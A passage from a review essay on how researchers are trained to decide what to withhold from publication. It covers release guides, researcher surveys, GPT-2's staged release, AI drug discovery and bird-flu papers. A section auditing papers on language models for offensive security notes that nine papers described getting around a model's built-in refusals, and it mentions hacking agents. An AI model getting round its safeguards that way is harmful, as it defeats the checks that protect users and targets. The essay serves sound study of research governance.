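| Online guide from the Partnership on AI | Researchers deciding how to publish | Detailed: release options, questions about misuse, and whom to tell in advance |
| Reference guide by Ungless and colleagues | People who build or evaluate language models | Brief: passages on dual use and staged release |
| Checklist by Kaffee and colleagues | Language researchers | Partial: risks of dual use and ways to reduce them |
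| ACL ethics checklist | Authors of language research papers | Mainly general ethics, such as a paper's limitations and the treatment of annotators |
| European Commission instructions | Researchers completing an ethics self-assessment | General: misuse and weaponisation, with little specific to robotics |

Some materials are closer to teaching. Ungless and colleagues drew on a 2023 conference tutorial, "Understanding Ethics in NLP Authoring and Reviewing" (NLP is natural language processing, the study of software that handles human language). Judging by its title, the tutorial covered the ethics of writing and reviewing papers, which is a broader subject than when to withhold results. Righetti and Boulanin recommended teaching materials from New York University's Center for Responsible AI and from a joint project of SIPRI and the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs. These come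 from their own institutions, so the recommendation is not an independent assessment of quality.

Righetti and Boulanin noted that major universities and companies also have ethics boards or compliance teams. The Partnership found that companies rarely publish the details of their internal reviews, so it is often unclear how far they consider social consequences. For the same reason, outsiders can seldom tell what a new employee learns about the process or when a researcher has to use it.

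### A syllabus assembled from the proposals

None of these groups wrote a syllabus for release training. The five-part syllabus below combines their suggestions, with the voice-cloning group as the class.

To assess the threat, the group would begin with questions from the Partnership on AI's online guide, such as who might want to misuse the system, whether they have the money, data and skill, and whether they could retrain the model on other recordings or combine it with another program. In another exercise from the guide, researchers imagine looking back in a year and regretting that they published, and then regretting that they did not. The second scenario is valuable because an exercise that covers only harm will tend to favour secrecy.

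The group could then place each threat on Righetti and Boulanin's grid, which multiplies likelihood by severity, each rated from 1 to 3. An unlikely disaster and a common nuisance both score 3. Their example labels a score of 3 medium risk in the grid but low risk in the key beneath it. Students could debate which label is right and whether two such different threats should have the same score.

The proposals conflict with earlier advice on whether to consider how soon another group would make the same discovery. The Partnership's guide includes this question, while Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately excluded it. A student should try both approaches, first as a member of one group facing a rival and then as someone writing a rule for the whole field.

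**Choosing a form of release.** The Partnership's guide adds licences and other terms of use to the choices of content, timing and distribution. It also gives narrower options for content. A research group could release only the data others need to evaluate the results, or code that trains a model on one processor but does not easily scale up to hundreds. Righetti and Boulanin included warnings to governments or colleagues about a risk that the researchers cannot manage themselves, and technical safeguards such as software that keeps a robot within a permitted area.

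Students would have to state who each release option would stop and what its drawbacks would be. A licence, for example, won't deter a fraudster willing to ignore it, but it may discourage a company from building a careless product.

Finding someone to consult is harder in machine learning than in computer security, because there is often no obvious person to notify. The Partnership's example was realistic fake video, which exploits human eyesight. Researchers who search widely for the right expert may also reveal the capability they are worried about. The Partnership suggested a pool of advisers bound by confidentiality agreements, including security specialists, social scientists and members of affected communities. Its 2021 recommendations listed a database of experts as future work.

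Students can practise taking other people's viewpoints before they have such contacts. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute proposed that reviewers imagine themselves in different social positions, using realistic fictional characters. One member of the voice-cloning group might play a pensioner who receives a call in a grandchild's voice, and another a patient who has lost the ability to speak and wants a synthetic voice. The Institute did not regard this as a substitute for a more diverse field, and students can draw only on what they already know about the people they imagine.

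**Practising on cases.** In a seminar format that the Partnership on AI suggested, one team imagines how a project could affect the world and another devises ways to prevent the harm. The Partnership's online guide describes several situations that would suit the exercise:

- A conference rejects a paper because the authors will not publish their data.
- A team discovers a serious risk halfway through a project, but its funding requires full publication.
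- A student reconstructs a dangerous system from the parts that its makers thought were safe to publish.
- A company uses safety as an excuse to protect its intellectual property.

In most of these cases, somebody has to negotiate with a funder, challenge an employer or accept a rejection, as well as identify a hazard. A student who has completed only a risk checklist will not have practised negotiating, challenging an employer or accepting a rejection.

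The Partnership offered a rough procedure for delaying a paper without losing credit for it. A research group tells reviewers at submission that it may want a delay. If the conference accepts the paper, the group asks the organisers to postpone publication until a particular date, and withdraws the paper if they refuse. The group also keeps a log of delayed papers to show employers. To prove when it had the result, it can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the paper's file. When the paper appears, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the file matches.

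The group would also set a date to reconsider. Ungless and colleagues recommended Risk Cards, each describing one risk, which developers update as they learn more, retesting their models each time. The Montreal Institute also pointed to events at NeurIPS and ICML where researchers publicly discuss the shortcomings of their earlier papers. A group that had delayed releasing its voice cloner could similarly report whether telephone companies used the time.

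Not everyone needs all five parts. It would make sense to teach every student how to recognise a hazardous result and whom to ask about it, and to teach the procedure for delaying a paper only to groups that have such a result.

### The objections

The Partnership on AI listed six ways its recommendations could go wrong, and it answered some of these concerns better than others. All six also apply to training.

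The most obvious drawback is time, because researchers work to conference deadlines and reviewers already have too many papers. Spending one extra hour on possible harms for each of the 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 would take about twelve years of full-time work, assuming 1,800 hours a year. The Partnership suggested a database of reviewers to spread the work and wanted the effort to match the importance of the paper. These limits on time support training everybody with a short lesson rather than a long compulsory course.

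Researchers may also resent a badly designed requirement and become more sceptical even of measures that work. The Partnership gave no single remedy, but it identified likely causes, including slow decisions, a lack of examples, unclear reasoning and senior staff who do not take the policy seriously. A course could supply examples and explain how reviewers reach decisions, but it can't make a laboratory director take the policy seriously. It may also make students more cynical if their supervisor ignores the procedure they were taught.

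Training might create false confidence, because nobody can foresee every consequence and a researcher who has finished a course may stop looking too soon. The Partnership was especially worried about treating evaluation as a single event, which implies that researchers should repeat it as a project develops. It offered no other safeguard against false confidence. Teachers could include cases in which careful people missed the main danger, so that students don't take a completed form as proof of safety.

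Authors may also face perverse incentives. Those who fear rejection may hide the worst risk, and those who must write more about important papers may understate their contribution. To address concealment, the Partnership recommended that reviewers reward candid discussion but never rely on it alone to judge how dangerous a paper is. It proposed no comparable remedy for authors who understate their results. To limit the attention hazard of describing misuse in detail, it suggested that authors submit the full account for review and remove sensitive parts before publication.

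Some researchers will see this as a threat to open science. Basic research often has no obvious benefit when it begins, and a nervous reviewer may mistake harmless work for something dangerous. The Partnership replied that researchers should publish most work as widely as possible and restrict it only in the rare cases where the risks outweigh the benefits of openness. The Montreal Institute considered whether strict norms would drive rejected work underground, and thought this unlikely because careers depend on respected conferences and journals. That argument is weaker in machine learning, where researchers can reach readers through preprints without any conference's approval.

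The last objection concerns whose values the training would teach. People differ in how much risk they will tolerate, and some ethical ideas do not translate easily into English, the language of most AI papers. The Partnership proposed discussing these differences more at conferences and using formats such as stories and parables at workshops. It also recommended international human rights law as a common reference. That law could help students identify whom a voice-cloning model might harm, but they would still have to decide how much fraud justifies withholding the model from patients who have lost their voices.

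## What do machine learning researchers believe and do about withholding results?

Three surveys of people in machine learning have covered openness or misuse. In the largest, most respondents wanted institutions to discuss possible harm before publishing. In a smaller survey of language researchers, nearly a third said they did nothing to prevent misuse.

### What researchers say

Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran the largest survey, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 researchers whose papers NeurIPS or ICML had accepted, and 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire. OpenAI was still withholding the full version of GPT-2 at the time, so the controversy was probably on many respondents' minds.

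The survey defined "pre-publication review" as a strong norm or policy of holding serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing. Twenty percent of respondents strongly agreed that research institutions should practise it, and another 39% somewhat agreed. Support was higher among respondents who knew more about AI safety or wanted it to have a higher priority. The proposal is modest, since a laboratory could follow it and still publish every paper.

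Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share seven parts of their work. Each respondent rated three parts, picked at random, on a six-point scale ending in "it must be shared every time". For a general description of the methods, 84% chose that last option, but only 22% did for the trained model. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers.

By this measure, the voice-cloning group could keep its model private without breaking a rule that most respondents considered absolute, as long as it described its method. A norm of withholding weights would therefore meet less resistance than a norm of withholding methods. The question covered how much to share but not the reasons for withholding, so someone who thinks a company may keep a model for profit could have given the same answer as someone worried about fraud.

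Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and tended to have fewer citations. The survey also left out anyone who had not published at the two conferences, including many engineers who build products. The answers date from three years before ChatGPT, so they reflect opinion at the start of the debate.

Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, surveyed natural language processing researchers about dual use, meaning the misuse of research. They advertised an anonymous questionnaire on Twitter, Reddit and professional mailing lists from April to June 2022. Of the 256 people who took part, only 48 completed it, most of them academics in Europe or North America. Although 77% said dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, only 46% said they thought about it often or always.

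When asked about preventing misuse, 32% of respondents said they took no steps, which was the most common answer. Another 23% chose topics they believed would be hard to misuse, but didn't explain how they identified such topics. Some added ethics statements to their papers or limited access to what they had made. Respondents mostly thought about misuse when developing an idea or writing a paper, and less often after submitting it. Kaffee and colleagues pointed out that harms are often clearer once a system exists. A group that stops thinking about harms at submission may miss its last chance to reconsider releasing its code and model.

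Only 37.5% of respondents felt positive about their institutions' support. Kaffee and colleagues responded with a checklist of eight questions. Five are about whether authors have stated the intended use of their materials, and whether anyone could use them for surveillance, military purposes, oppression or manipulation. The other three are about whether authors have used available resources to limit misuse, whether their institution has given them ethics training that covered misuse, and whether an ethics board has approved the work.

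None of the eight questions covers which parts of a result to release, when, or to whom, so an author could answer them all and still have no plan for releasing the model. A large conference could ask every author the question about training and count how many had been taught anything about misuse. Kaffee and colleagues thought such teaching should be a core part of a researcher's education, but noted that it would miss people who build language tools without formal research training.

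In October 2024, van Miltenburg surveyed the Association for Computational Linguistics' special interest group on software that writes text (*Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, 2025), after the Association's board asked its groups to report on the harms their work might cause. Only 23 of the 400 to 500 people on the group's mailing list replied. They named scams, disinformation and impersonation, as well as job losses and the energy that models consume.

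Van Miltenburg asked about ways to reduce these harms but not specifically about withholding results. Respondents suggested watermarks, safeguards inside models, and courses or workshops that might reach younger researchers. One suggestion was to make as much work as possible open source so that others could criticise it. Two respondents doubted that the exercise was useful, and one of them asked what negative effects anyone could name for matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink.

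| Survey | Date | Responses | Closest question to withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | September–October 2019 | 524 of 3,030 conference authors | How openly to share each part of a result |
| Kaffee and colleagues | April–June 2022 | 48 complete, from 256 participants | What respondents do to prevent misuse |
| van Miltenburg | October 2024 | 23 from a list of 400–500 | How to reduce harmful effects |

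Between 2019 and 2024, the survey questions widened from publication to misuse and then to almost any unwanted effect, and the samples shrank. The surveys also reached different people, so they can't show whether researchers have become more willing to withhold results. At least one opponent answered Kaffee and colleagues' survey, commenting "Please don't ruin science," but Kaffee and colleagues suspected that people interested in misuse were more likely to finish the questionnaire. If so, the share who take no precautions may be higher among language researchers in general than in their sample.

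### What researchers report doing

Published papers offer a check on what researchers say in surveys. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) examines research that uses language models for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A program that does this automatically could also attack systems without permission, so researchers in this area almost certainly know their work could be misused.

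The first version of the audit covered 16 papers describing 15 prototypes. Happe and Cito each read the papers and noted recurring themes, then agreed on a common list and reread the papers. They found that 13 of the 15 prototypes came with some mention of ethics. A 2026 revision extended the audit to 54 papers and used a fixed codebook. Two language models also coded the papers as a check, and the authors reviewed every disagreement.

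In the larger set, 31 papers (57%) acknowledged that the work had a dual use, and eight (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure against misuse, or about a third if general security advice counts. 91% described protecting the researchers' own test environment from accidents. Only 7% documented a weighing of harms against benefits and an explicit decision to go ahead. The earlier figure of 13 out of 15 counted papers that mentioned ethics, which is an easier test to pass than recognising dual use, and the second audit covered many more papers, so the fall to 57% doesn't mean that authors became less careful.

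The audit records what authors wrote, so a team that took precautions without mentioning them appears to have taken none. Happe called such cases gaps in reporting and did not accuse anyone of misconduct. He also had a stake in the subject, because his own prototypes were among those in the first version, which openly favoured releasing this kind of tool.

#### Is unreleased code a precaution?

Of the 54 papers, 27 came with neither source code nor prompts (the written instructions given to the language model). Only four of the 27 gave security as the reason. The other 23 teams may also have been worried about misuse, or they may have had untidy code, a cautious employer or plans for a product.

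Papers that withheld material recognised dual use less often (12 of 27, or 44%) than papers that released it (19 of 27, or 70%). With so few papers the difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that unreleased code usually reflects concern about harm. If most of the teams that withheld material without saying why had been worried, their papers should have discussed dual use at least as often as the others.

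Happe also tried the most generous interpretation, counting every unreleased prototype and every piece of general advice as a countermeasure. This raises the number of papers with a countermeasure from eight to 38, or 70%. The share of teams that took precautions could therefore be almost anywhere between 15% and 70%, depending on the intentions of those that didn't explain their choices. Researchers could easily be taught to include one sentence in each paper saying what they withheld and why, which would remove most of this uncertainty.

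Researchers who did explain their decisions disagreed. Richard Fang and colleagues, who built agents that hack websites, withheld the detailed steps because they thought releasing them would do more harm than good. CyBench, a set of hacking tests for language models, published its code so that others could reproduce the results and build on them. Happe and Cito sided with CyBench. They compared these systems to the general-purpose attack tools that security researchers already publish, and thought that greater autonomy called for measures such as human supervision rather than secrecy. A good objection, raised in the revised audit, is that an attacker who downloads a prototype can remove its safeguards.

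Release training could also teach students to check that a paper's ethics section describes the same system as its results. One team reported that its system had fully succeeded in five of ten test networks, then argued in its ethics section that the system's few attack methods would limit the harm it could do. Training could also cover reporting weaknesses to the companies best placed to fix them. Nine papers (17%) described getting around a language model's built-in refusals, but none mentioned reporting this to the company that made the model.

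### GPT-2

Most researchers who have an opinion about withholding formed it partly from the case of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. The model was trained to predict the next word on text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could often continue for several coherent paragraphs. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language on a large scale. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, training code and dataset.

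OpenAI said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected some researchers to be able to rebuild the model, but it aimed to limit how many could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss publication norms. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but did not yet have a schedule for releasing larger versions.

The schedule dates from May, when OpenAI adopted staged release. The table lists each version's size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

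| 2019 | Largest public version | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Published a paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Gave larger versions to selected partners and published samples of the models' output |
| August | 774 million | Published a standard legal agreement for sharing models with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Published a program for detecting the model's text |

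*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes how OpenAI decided on its May release. OpenAI considered how easily different users could produce coherent text, how soon others would replicate the model, whether anyone was already misusing it, and how much demand there was for good uses. It also consulted outside experts. It assigned no weights to these considerations and said it remained uncertain about some of them.

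#### Reactions and replications

The day after OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-2, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the response of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recorded another complaint, that withholding the model would make it harder for other researchers to verify the results. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to start a norm, even if they didn't think this model was especially dangerous.

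The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Critics had compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which also lets people make fakes. The essay replied that faking media had never been so easy and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. This argument applies to a whole class of technology, so it doesn't settle how much more harm the full model would do than the small one OpenAI had already released.

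*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reported that two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling had trained their own version of GPT-2, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing that Google provided. They released the weights while OpenAI was still withholding its own. They argued that many other people could do the same, and that large language models were the best available way to detect text written by such models.

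The two students adapted code from the fake-news generator Grover, and much of that code and many of its settings worked for GPT-2 with few changes. In this real example of the composition problem, the Grover team had followed OpenAI's lead and withheld the largest versions of its model, but the code it published helped the students reproduce the GPT-2 model that OpenAI was withholding.

OpenAI's secrecy about its GPT-2 dataset unintentionally gave Brown University graduate students a reason to build and publish a substitute, OpenWebText. Many projects unconnected with GPT-2 have since used it. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month.

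According to CSET, Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced on Twitter that he had replicated GPT-2 and would release it in defiance of OpenAI. After talking to OpenAI and other researchers, he changed his mind and kept his version private. His case is some evidence that conversation can change a decision like this, but withholding his version did not keep the capability private, because the Brown students published theirs.

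By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It found these conversations difficult because they involved secrets about unreleased systems, and because it was often unclear whom to approach in another organisation. The Brown students also tried several times to reach GPT-2's authors with technical questions and failed. If laboratories want to coordinate, they will need somebody whose job is to answer such messages.

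#### What OpenAI learned

OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and reported on the preceding nine months. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions. On a ten-point scale, the 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said that the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. The August release had raised the score by 0.65 points and the November release by 0.19, so by this measure, waiting the last three months probably gave little protection.

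A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone. Publishing the detector would help people study detection but also help attackers evade it.

OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2. It saw people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but found no code or instructions for doing so. This could mean that staged release worked, that the model was never very dangerous, or, as OpenAI acknowledged, that misuse went unnoticed. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations, because no similar laboratory had released a comparable model all at once and the public could use the smaller versions of GPT-2 throughout.

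Both critics and supporters of withholding can therefore cite this case. Critics can say that OpenAI withheld a fairly harmless model for nine months while students rebuilt it. Supporters can answer that OpenAI could not have known in February that the model was fairly harmless, and that the delay allowed time for studies of credibility and detection that might not otherwise have happened. The supporters have the better argument about February. By November, other organisations had already released larger language models, so withholding this one any longer would have protected little. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule partly to give the field a complete example.

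#### Who copied it

Several groups followed OpenAI's example within months. OpenAI lists among them Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine learning models, which decided not to release a large conversational model, and the Grover team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, explaining that this matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2.

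AI21's explanation relied on what other organisations had done. This approach saves each group from having to assess the risk again, but it also means that a group's limit changes whenever others change theirs. Once a few organisations had released larger models, a group reasoning as AI21 did would have had no grounds for holding back.

OpenAI compiled this list while defending its policy, and the list ends in August 2019. It shows that others quickly copied staged release, but not that the practice lasted. At the end of that year, CSET concluded that machine learning researchers had not agreed on firm norms. Large laboratories have since written internal publication rules, which bind only their own staff.

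### A warning from drug discovery

In the GPT-2 case, the laboratory itself raised the possibility of misuse. A small company that used machine learning to look for medicines considered it only after a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited it to. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, who worked at the company, then found that its software could propose highly toxic molecules, including known nerve agents. They reported this with Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

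Urbina and colleagues published the finding as a warning but withheld the list of molecules. In Ovadya and Whittlestone's terms, they held back a data hazard and accepted an attention hazard. That choice makes sense if the people who most need the warning are other drug designers who have never thought about the problem, but less sense if the main audience is someone looking for a weapon, who would learn that the approach works. The team also recognised that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to produce them again.

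The most important detail for release training is that the company's scientists had not considered this kind of misuse before the invitation, even though they knew a great deal about toxicity from working to avoid it. They understood from that expertise how serious the result was once they had it. But they worked on computers, and they thought of security as a matter for people who handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals.

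The team pointed to the Hague Ethical Guidelines, a set of principles for responsible conduct in chemistry, as a possible model for companies that use AI to design drugs. It also wanted universities to extend ethics training to computing students early in their careers. Other laboratories could copy the decision to withhold the molecules more easily than the judgement behind it, because the paper doesn't give criteria for deciding what to publish in future cases.

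### An outside gatekeeper

Microsoft researchers and their partners went further in 2025 and handed decisions about access to another organisation. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check for dangerous requests. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues found that AI could redesign hazardous proteins in ways that some of this software missed. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers to improve detection, though the improved versions still missed a small share of the redesigned proteins.

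The paper openly reports its main findings, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the sensitive data and code. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and biosecurity experts review each request. Successful applicants sign a use agreement before they receive anything.

IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how much harm it could do, with low-risk summaries at the bottom, sensitive technical data higher up, and working software at the top. Someone who wants to check a result may need less of the material than someone who wants to rerun the whole study. IBBIS can lower the restrictions on material that is no longer dangerous, and the arrangement provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

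This solves two problems that OpenAI had with GPT-2. The authors don't have to judge every applicant themselves, and a rejected applicant can't so easily accuse them of protecting a product. Readers also know where to apply, whereas the Brown students got no answer. But the scheme costs money, and Microsoft funded IBBIS to run it. A university group with a voice cloner would have to find funding and an organisation with the right expertise.

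The case was also unusually suitable for controlled access because few people have a legitimate need for the material, and the defenders were a small group of companies that the authors could identify and help in advance. By contrast, many people might want a voice-cloning model, including translators, patients, audio editors and thousands of researchers.

Other authors can cite the publication in *Science* as a precedent when an editor asks them to release everything. The 2026 proposal to control access to a narrow band of pathogen data applies similar reasoning to training data, though the similarity alone doesn't show that its supporters were copying IBBIS. For machine learning researchers, the easiest part to copy may be the application form, which asks for a name, an employer and a purpose, but it is harder to find reviewers who can tell a good purpose from a bad one.

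## How do life scientists learn what not to publish?

Biology was one of the models for release training. Life-science editors have had guidelines for dangerous papers since 2003, and the US government has had an advisory board on the subject since 2004. But in a 2022 survey of life scientists at one American university, only 7% of those asked had ever had training on the risks of releasing information. Far more had learned about laboratory safety.

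### From safe experiments to sensitive papers

Biologists often trace their tradition of self-regulation to a 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, where scientists drew up guidelines for the safe use of recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining DNA from different organisms. According to *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012), many people regard the meeting as a model of how scientists can govern themselves. But the guidelines were about doing experiments safely, so Asilomar is a weaker precedent for deciding what to publish.

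Publication became the issue in 2001, when Australian scientists reported that adding a gene to the mousepox virus made it kill even immunised and naturally resistant mice. They had been trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents. As Rappert (2014) recounts in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, critics worried that the published technique might also make smallpox deadlier. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters later that year, George Poste, who chaired a US Defense Department task force on bioterrorism, said biology had to "lose its innocence". He wanted procedures for vetting or classifying research, and warned that others might impose harsher controls if scientists didn't start the discussion themselves.

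In early 2003, 32 journal editors, most of them American, agreed to modify or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their potential benefit to society. According to the editorial *Dual dual-use research of concern*, they also held that a paper must contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work.

These two principles can conflict. The National Academies' *Results of the Survey* (2009) reports that the 11 journals of the American Society for Microbiology had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts by 2008. They modified four, and two others went unpublished because their authors would not supply full methods. The Society thought that omitting methods would undermine science, since nobody could repeat the work. A microbiologist who wanted to withhold a dangerous step could therefore lose the whole publication.

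The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* in 2004. A committee under Gerald Fink listed seven kinds of experiment that needed review before they began, or at least before full publication. These included making a vaccine ineffective, helping a microbe resist treatment, and making a microbe more virulent or easier to transmit. The committee wanted universities' existing biosafety committees to review them. It also asked professional societies to create programmes to teach scientists about the problem, which was an early call for something close to release training.

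The government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity the same year. Almost any life science research could help somebody do harm, so in 2007 the board defined a narrower class, "dual-use research of concern", as research that could reasonably be expected to produce results others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The scientist in charge of a project would assess it first, and the university would review any project the scientist identified. The board also proposed compulsory training, which the scheme needed because, like Navaie's, it relied on scientists to notice hazards in their own work. Successive administrations gave no official response to the proposal for more than four years.

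### The bird flu papers

The board's hardest case came in late 2011. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each modified H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely passes from person to person. Their versions could spread through the air between ferrets, which both groups used as a model for mammals. One group had submitted its paper to *Science* and the other to *Nature*.

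Board members discussed the papers among themselves and with both lead authors. In December 2011, all 23 members recommended that the journals remove key details and make them available only to researchers who needed to know. The journals and authors had no legal duty to comply, but they agreed. *Science* did so on the condition that the government provide a written plan for giving the missing details to all responsible scientists who asked for them.

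Soon afterwards, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment and later extended the pause to about a year. The board's chairman, Paul Keim, called it "an Asilomar moment".

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting in Geneva, where participants heard unpublished information about the experiments. Afterwards, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to consider revised manuscripts with more information about how the viruses spread. In late March the board reversed its advice and recommended publishing both papers, one of them by a vote of 12 to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later.

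The board's official reason was that the new information made the research look less immediately useful to an attacker and more useful to public health. Ken Berns, a member, told Holtcamp of a more practical reason, which was that the world had no good mechanism for sending the details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job. (IBBIS did that job for the protein-design paper of 2025.) Another member complained in a leaked letter that the board had been biased towards finding a way "to get us out of this difficult situation".

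If Berns was right, the board's first recommendation depended on an institution that didn't exist. A course could use the case to teach researchers to find a gatekeeper before promising controlled access.

The board in this case could only advise, and the editors made the final decision. In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a study of how terrorists might poison the US milk supply, despite a government request not to. Its editors argued that the public should know about the danger and that open inquiry makes people safer.

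Few other journals had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. David Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences surveyed a random sample of 400 life-science journals. Of the 155 that responded, 12 (7.7%) had one. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without ever having heard the term. Another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant running two kinds of peer review.

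A less famous case from 2013 may be a better example for students. Researchers who had found a new type of botulinum toxin, which had no effective treatment, consulted several US agencies and then asked a journal to publish their paper without the toxin's genetic sequence until somebody had developed an antitoxin. The journal agreed. Unlike the flu researchers, they decided for themselves what to leave out and set a condition for releasing it.

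### What working scientists had picked up

By the time of the flu controversy, researchers had spent several years studying what ordinary biologists knew about dual-use concerns. Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert held seminars with British academics and reported on them in 2005. Later authors cite their report among studies that found many life scientists had not heard of these concerns, understood them narrowly, or resisted the idea that their own work might raise them. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) lists research with similar findings in eight countries, including the United States, Australia, Kenya and Ukraine.

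The National Academies and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) invited 10,000 of the association's life scientists to take part in the largest survey, and 1,570 completed the questionnaire. Of the 1,744 people who answered a question about their own conduct, 260 (15%) said they had changed how they did or managed research because somebody might misuse it for bioterrorism.

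This surprised most of the committee that ran the survey. The committee had asked 59 people at a biosecurity conference to guess how many US life scientists had taken such steps, and 43 guessed fewer than ten.

Most of the changes came long before publication, in ways that no editor or review board would see. The most common was saying less about the research in conversation, which 156 people reported. Seventy-two had decided against working with particular people, but only 38 had modified a manuscript and 24 had decided not to submit one.

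The 15% figure is probably too high for life scientists in general. A quarter of respondents said they had worked with the dangerous microbes and toxins that the US government regulates. The committee thought that was implausibly many and suspected that people interested in biosecurity had been more likely to reply. If nobody who ignored the invitation had changed anything, the 15% would fall to below 3%.

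The survey also hints at how people act when they are cautious but untrained. A few respondents wrote that the main danger came from foreign students and colleagues, which disturbed the committee. Choosing collaborators by nationality is easier than judging what a result would add to an attacker's abilities, but it may do nothing for security. Training could at least give researchers a better way to judge risk.

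Many respondents did not know whether their field had rules on dual-use research, so any such rules were unlikely to guide their decisions. More than two-thirds did not know whether journals in their area had a policy on dual-use papers. About 82% wanted scientific societies to have a code of conduct for such research, but 66% couldn't say whether a society they belonged to had one. Eighty-five people believed they belonged to a society with a code and named the AAAS, which has none.

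However, almost 90% of them agreed that senior scientists should train their staff and students about dual-use research, and 68% wanted universities to teach students about it. A majority even supported compulsory training for scientists, while only 26% wanted more federal oversight.

Swiss scientists expressed much the same preference a few years later. The Swiss Academy of Sciences had planned to write a code of conduct and held discussions with 46 scientists from more than 30 academic institutes. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018) describes these discussions. People who worked with dangerous microbes, and some synthetic biologists, said they discussed misuse regularly. Elsewhere, awareness of misuse was low, even among safety officers and managers. Graduate students said their universities had taught them about research integrity and biosafety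 but never about misuse.

Most participants doubted that a code would be useful. Some thought the existing examples were too negative, others wanted more specific instructions, and many asked how anyone would enforce a code. The codes also disagree, with Germany's Max Planck Society and the Royal Netherlands Academy suggesting changes to how scientists communicate some results, while the German Research Foundation stresses unrestricted communication. The Swiss Academy dropped its planned code and instead published a brochure with six issues for researchers to consider, illustrated with real projects.

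Almost everyone in the Swiss discussions favoured education. Scientists may like it partly because it is less demanding than regulation, so their support is weak evidence that it works. A few participants thought it wouldn't be enough in a competitive system that doesn't reward researchers for reporting risks, and proposed extra funding for projects that included an examination of their own security.

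### One university in 2022

The most useful survey for release training is *Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025), which asked separately about accidents, misuse and the release of information. It covered people at a leading US research university who directly manipulated DNA or RNA in living things. The survey went to 347 people by email in early 2022, and 183 responded. Excluding those who rushed through it or failed an attention check left 127.

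The WHO divides biological risks into three categories. Biosafety concerns accidental release or exposure, and biosecurity concerns people who deliberately use a laboratory's materials to cause harm. The third, dual-use information risk, is the one that matters for publication, because it covers papers and other shared information that make it easier for someone else to do harm.

Greene and colleagues kept the questionnaire short by randomly assigning each participant to one branch of it. Three branches contained the same questions about different risks, and 22 people in a fourth branch answered other questions. Some people skipped questions, so a question often has fewer answers than there were people assigned to its branch.

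| | Lab accidents | Deliberate misuse | Information release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants assigned | 35 | 37 | 33 |
| Had received training | 70% | 13% | 7% |
| Accepted an unofficial responsibility to consider the risk | 71% | 82% | 93% |
| Non-faculty who met their own standard | 4 of 19 | 1 of 24 | 4 of 22 |
| Faculty who met their own standard | 3 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 6 |

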